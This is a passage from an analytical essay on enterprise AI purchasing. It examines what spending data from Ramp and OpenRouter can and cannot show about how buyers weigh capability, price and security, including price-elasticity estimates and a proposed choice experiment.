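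The index also counts a business with one $20 subscription the same as a business that spends millions. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts its coverage at more than 85,000 US businesses. Kharazian reports that the top 1%, about 850 businesses, generate 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group. The top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median business spent $16.32. Most of the top 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams made 72% of the AI purchases that Ramp could assign to a department. So total spending on Ramp mostly reflects what engineers at several hundred similar companies prefer.

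Those engineers can also change vendors more easily than most buyers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* notes that OpenAI's coding agent does the same tasks more cheaply and describes the cost of switching between the vendors' models as minimal. VentureBeat's respondents typically needed weeks to replace a model in a production system. Both can be right, because a programmer can try a different coding agent the same afternoon, while a company that changes the model behind an insurance claims agent has to retest it. Spending on coding tools will therefore respond faster to a better or cheaper model than other spending will.

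OpenRouter's users are also unusual buyers, since most are app developers. Menlo Ventures has invested in OpenRouter, so it has a stake in presenting the marketplace's traffic as a sign of where AI is heading. The 2026 paper *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* notes that prices collected from the website are list prices, which may not be what customers paid.

None of these sources records why a company bought a model, because invoices and usage logs don't include reasons. This makes the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 hard to interpret. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Kharazian found adoption of the model disappointing and blamed both its price and data-retention requirements set by regulators. Anthropic had warned customers that it would have to keep their Fable data for 30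 days. If the retention rule put buyers off, this would be a rare case of a data-protection term reducing a leading developer's sales. But Сизов adds that Anthropic built Fable 5 for a narrower set of uses than a general chatbot. Price, data retention and the narrower set of uses could each explain slow sales, and Ramp's data can't show how much each contributed.

### How demand responds to price

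The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold changes when the price rises by 1%. It is normally negative. If it is between 0 and −1, a price cut lowers the seller's revenue, because the extra sales don't make up for the lower price. If it is below −1, a price cut raises revenue.

Suppose a company that hosts an open-weight model sells a billion tokens a day at $1 per million, earning $1,000, and then cuts the price to 90 cents. With an elasticity of −1.11, daily sales rise to about 1.124 billion tokens (0.9 to the power of −1.11) and revenue rises to about $1,012. With an elasticity of −0.55, sales rise to about 1.06 billion tokens and revenue falls to about $954.

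Both elasticities come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter data with additional records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

Comparing expensive models with cheap ones gives a misleading elasticity. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues got round this by comparing different hosts of the same open-weight model. Some of these models have more than 20 hosts, with different prices. The researchers estimated an equation of this form:

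log(daily tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

Here β is the elasticity, and the context length is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Fixed effects are constants that account for differences the researchers can't measure. With only a constant for each date, the elasticity was −0.55. Adding a constant for each model, which accounts for quality, changed it to −1.08. The researchers' preferred version, which has one constant for each model on each day and another for each pairing of model and host, gives −1.11.

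The 95% confidence interval for that last estimate runs from about −0.68 to −1.54, so it's unclear whether a price cut would raise or lower a host's revenue. OpenRouter also lets customers leave the choice of host to its software, which takes price into account. Some of the measured response therefore comes from the software, and customers may care less about price than −1.11 suggests, even though they are choosing between copies of the same model.

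The study doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic would lose to OpenAI by raising its prices, because it leaves out closed models. Those models cost nearly the same from every host, so Demirer and colleagues didn't have the price differences they needed. The estimate also covers only short-run changes, while a company may take a year to redesign a process around cheaper AI.

Monthly totals are a poor substitute for this kind of estimate. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If total token spending rose about 1%, the number of tokens must have risen about 28% (1.01 ÷ 0.79), which looks like an elasticity of about −1. But the average price falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no vendor changes its prices, and demand for AI was already growing.

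Other studies put more emphasis on quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic (not the yearly report of the same name), concludes that demand is inelastic overall. It attributes heavy use of expensive models to companies with critical tasks, and finds hobbyists and automated developer pipelines much more sensitive to price. It also argues that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better "or has a trust advantage", but traffic data can't separate those two reasons. Costly models are also often the better ones, so their heavy use may be weaker evidence of low price sensitivity than it seems. Accounting for this moved Demirer and colleagues' estimate from −0.55 to −1.08.

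Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a report from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. Among business customers who call the model from their own software, the most common tasks tended to cost more, and Anthropic inferred that capabilities matter more than cost. This is weak evidence about how companies choose a vendor, because every customer in the data had already chosen Claude. A task can also cost more because it involves a lot of text, and be common because it saves a lot of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, given its prices.

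Demirer and colleagues have better evidence that buyers want quality, but only as much as a task needs. On a scale where the best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. Yet 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programming used the most capable models on average (0.51) and translation the least capable (0.32). Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and only $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure suggests that high-stakes work doesn't always go to expensive models, but it may not represent large law firms, since few are likely to send their contracts through OpenRouter.

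Usage data also support Menlo's finding that most companies that change models upgrade with the same vendor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. The data are harder to square with Andreessen Horowitz's survey, in which 81% of companies said they were using or testing models from three or more families. On Azure, over half of companies used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of those using several sent more than 90% of their usage to one. These figures don't contradict the survey, because Azure offered few models from OpenAI's rivals at the time and its customers include smaller companies. But they suggest that many of the models a company reports using are experiments.

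### The missing choice experiment

A choice experiment could measure what purchase records leave out, because the researcher decides how the products differ. We know of no experiment in which business buyers trade off security, guardrails or human oversight against capability and price, although academic journals may contain a little-known one.

The closest example is a single question from a software vendor. Perspective AI's *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* asked 43 enterprise buyers whether they would accept a model that was 10% less accurate in return for 20% faster integration, and 32 of them (74%) refused. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be 13 points. The result doesn't show how much faster integration would have to be to change those buyers' minds, and the question didn't cover price or security.

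A better experiment would include products that fail a security requirement. Suppose one model completes 80% of a company's tasks and stores no data, and another completes 85% and stores data for 30 days. The researcher then raises the second model's success rate to 90% and then 95%, and in other rounds lowers its price. If more buyers choose it as it improves or gets cheaper, they are trading data protection for capability or savings, and the researcher can calculate how much of either makes up for the 30 days of storage. If almost nobody chooses it at any of these success rates or prices, data protection is an entry requirement for these buyers.

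The researcher would have to vary controls on the agent separately from data protection, for example by offering the same two models with and without a way to stop them mid-task. Otherwise, the results would mix the two, as most of the surveys do. Some buyers would still want to look responsible, but they would have to give up capability or money in every round to do so.

### Why spending on capable models fits two explanations

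Ramp's data are consistent with Menlo's summary that companies spend their money on the most capable models. Kharazian reports that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. These figures don't show that buyers give little weight to security.

Suppose buyers give each vendor a score:

score = a × capability + b × security − c × price

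The numbers a, b and c are the weights. Buyers choose the vendor with the higher score, so only the difference between the scores matters. If two vendors are equally secure, the security terms cancel out, whatever the value of b. Buyers who don't care about security (b = 0) would make the same purchases as buyers who care about it more than anything else. So would buyers who treat security as an entry requirement that every leading vendor meets. Their purchases would differ only if a vendor stopped meeting that requirement.

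To separate these explanations, researchers need data on purchases in which security differs but the model is the same. OpenRouter may already have suitable data. Demirer and colleagues note that hosts of the same open-weight model differ in nationality and in what they do with customers' data, and OpenRouter's pages list data-retention policies. They didn't estimate the effect of these policies, and their preferred equation includes a constant for each model and host that absorbs the effect of any policy that doesn't change over time. Another study could compare hosts that store data with hosts that don't, at similar prices and speeds. The result would come from real purchases, but it would apply mainly to start-ups and app developers, who are probably less strict about security than banks.

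Guardrails may also affect how long a sale takes. *AI Vendor Race*, a Gartner research summary (Lee, 2026), reports that technology CEOs rank security and AI risks lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. Lee still advises them to build guardrails, because these shorten the sales process by removing friction for buyers. If so, a vendor with good guardrails might win the same customer at the same price but, say, three months sooner. Ramp's index would show the month of the first payment but not how long the security review took.
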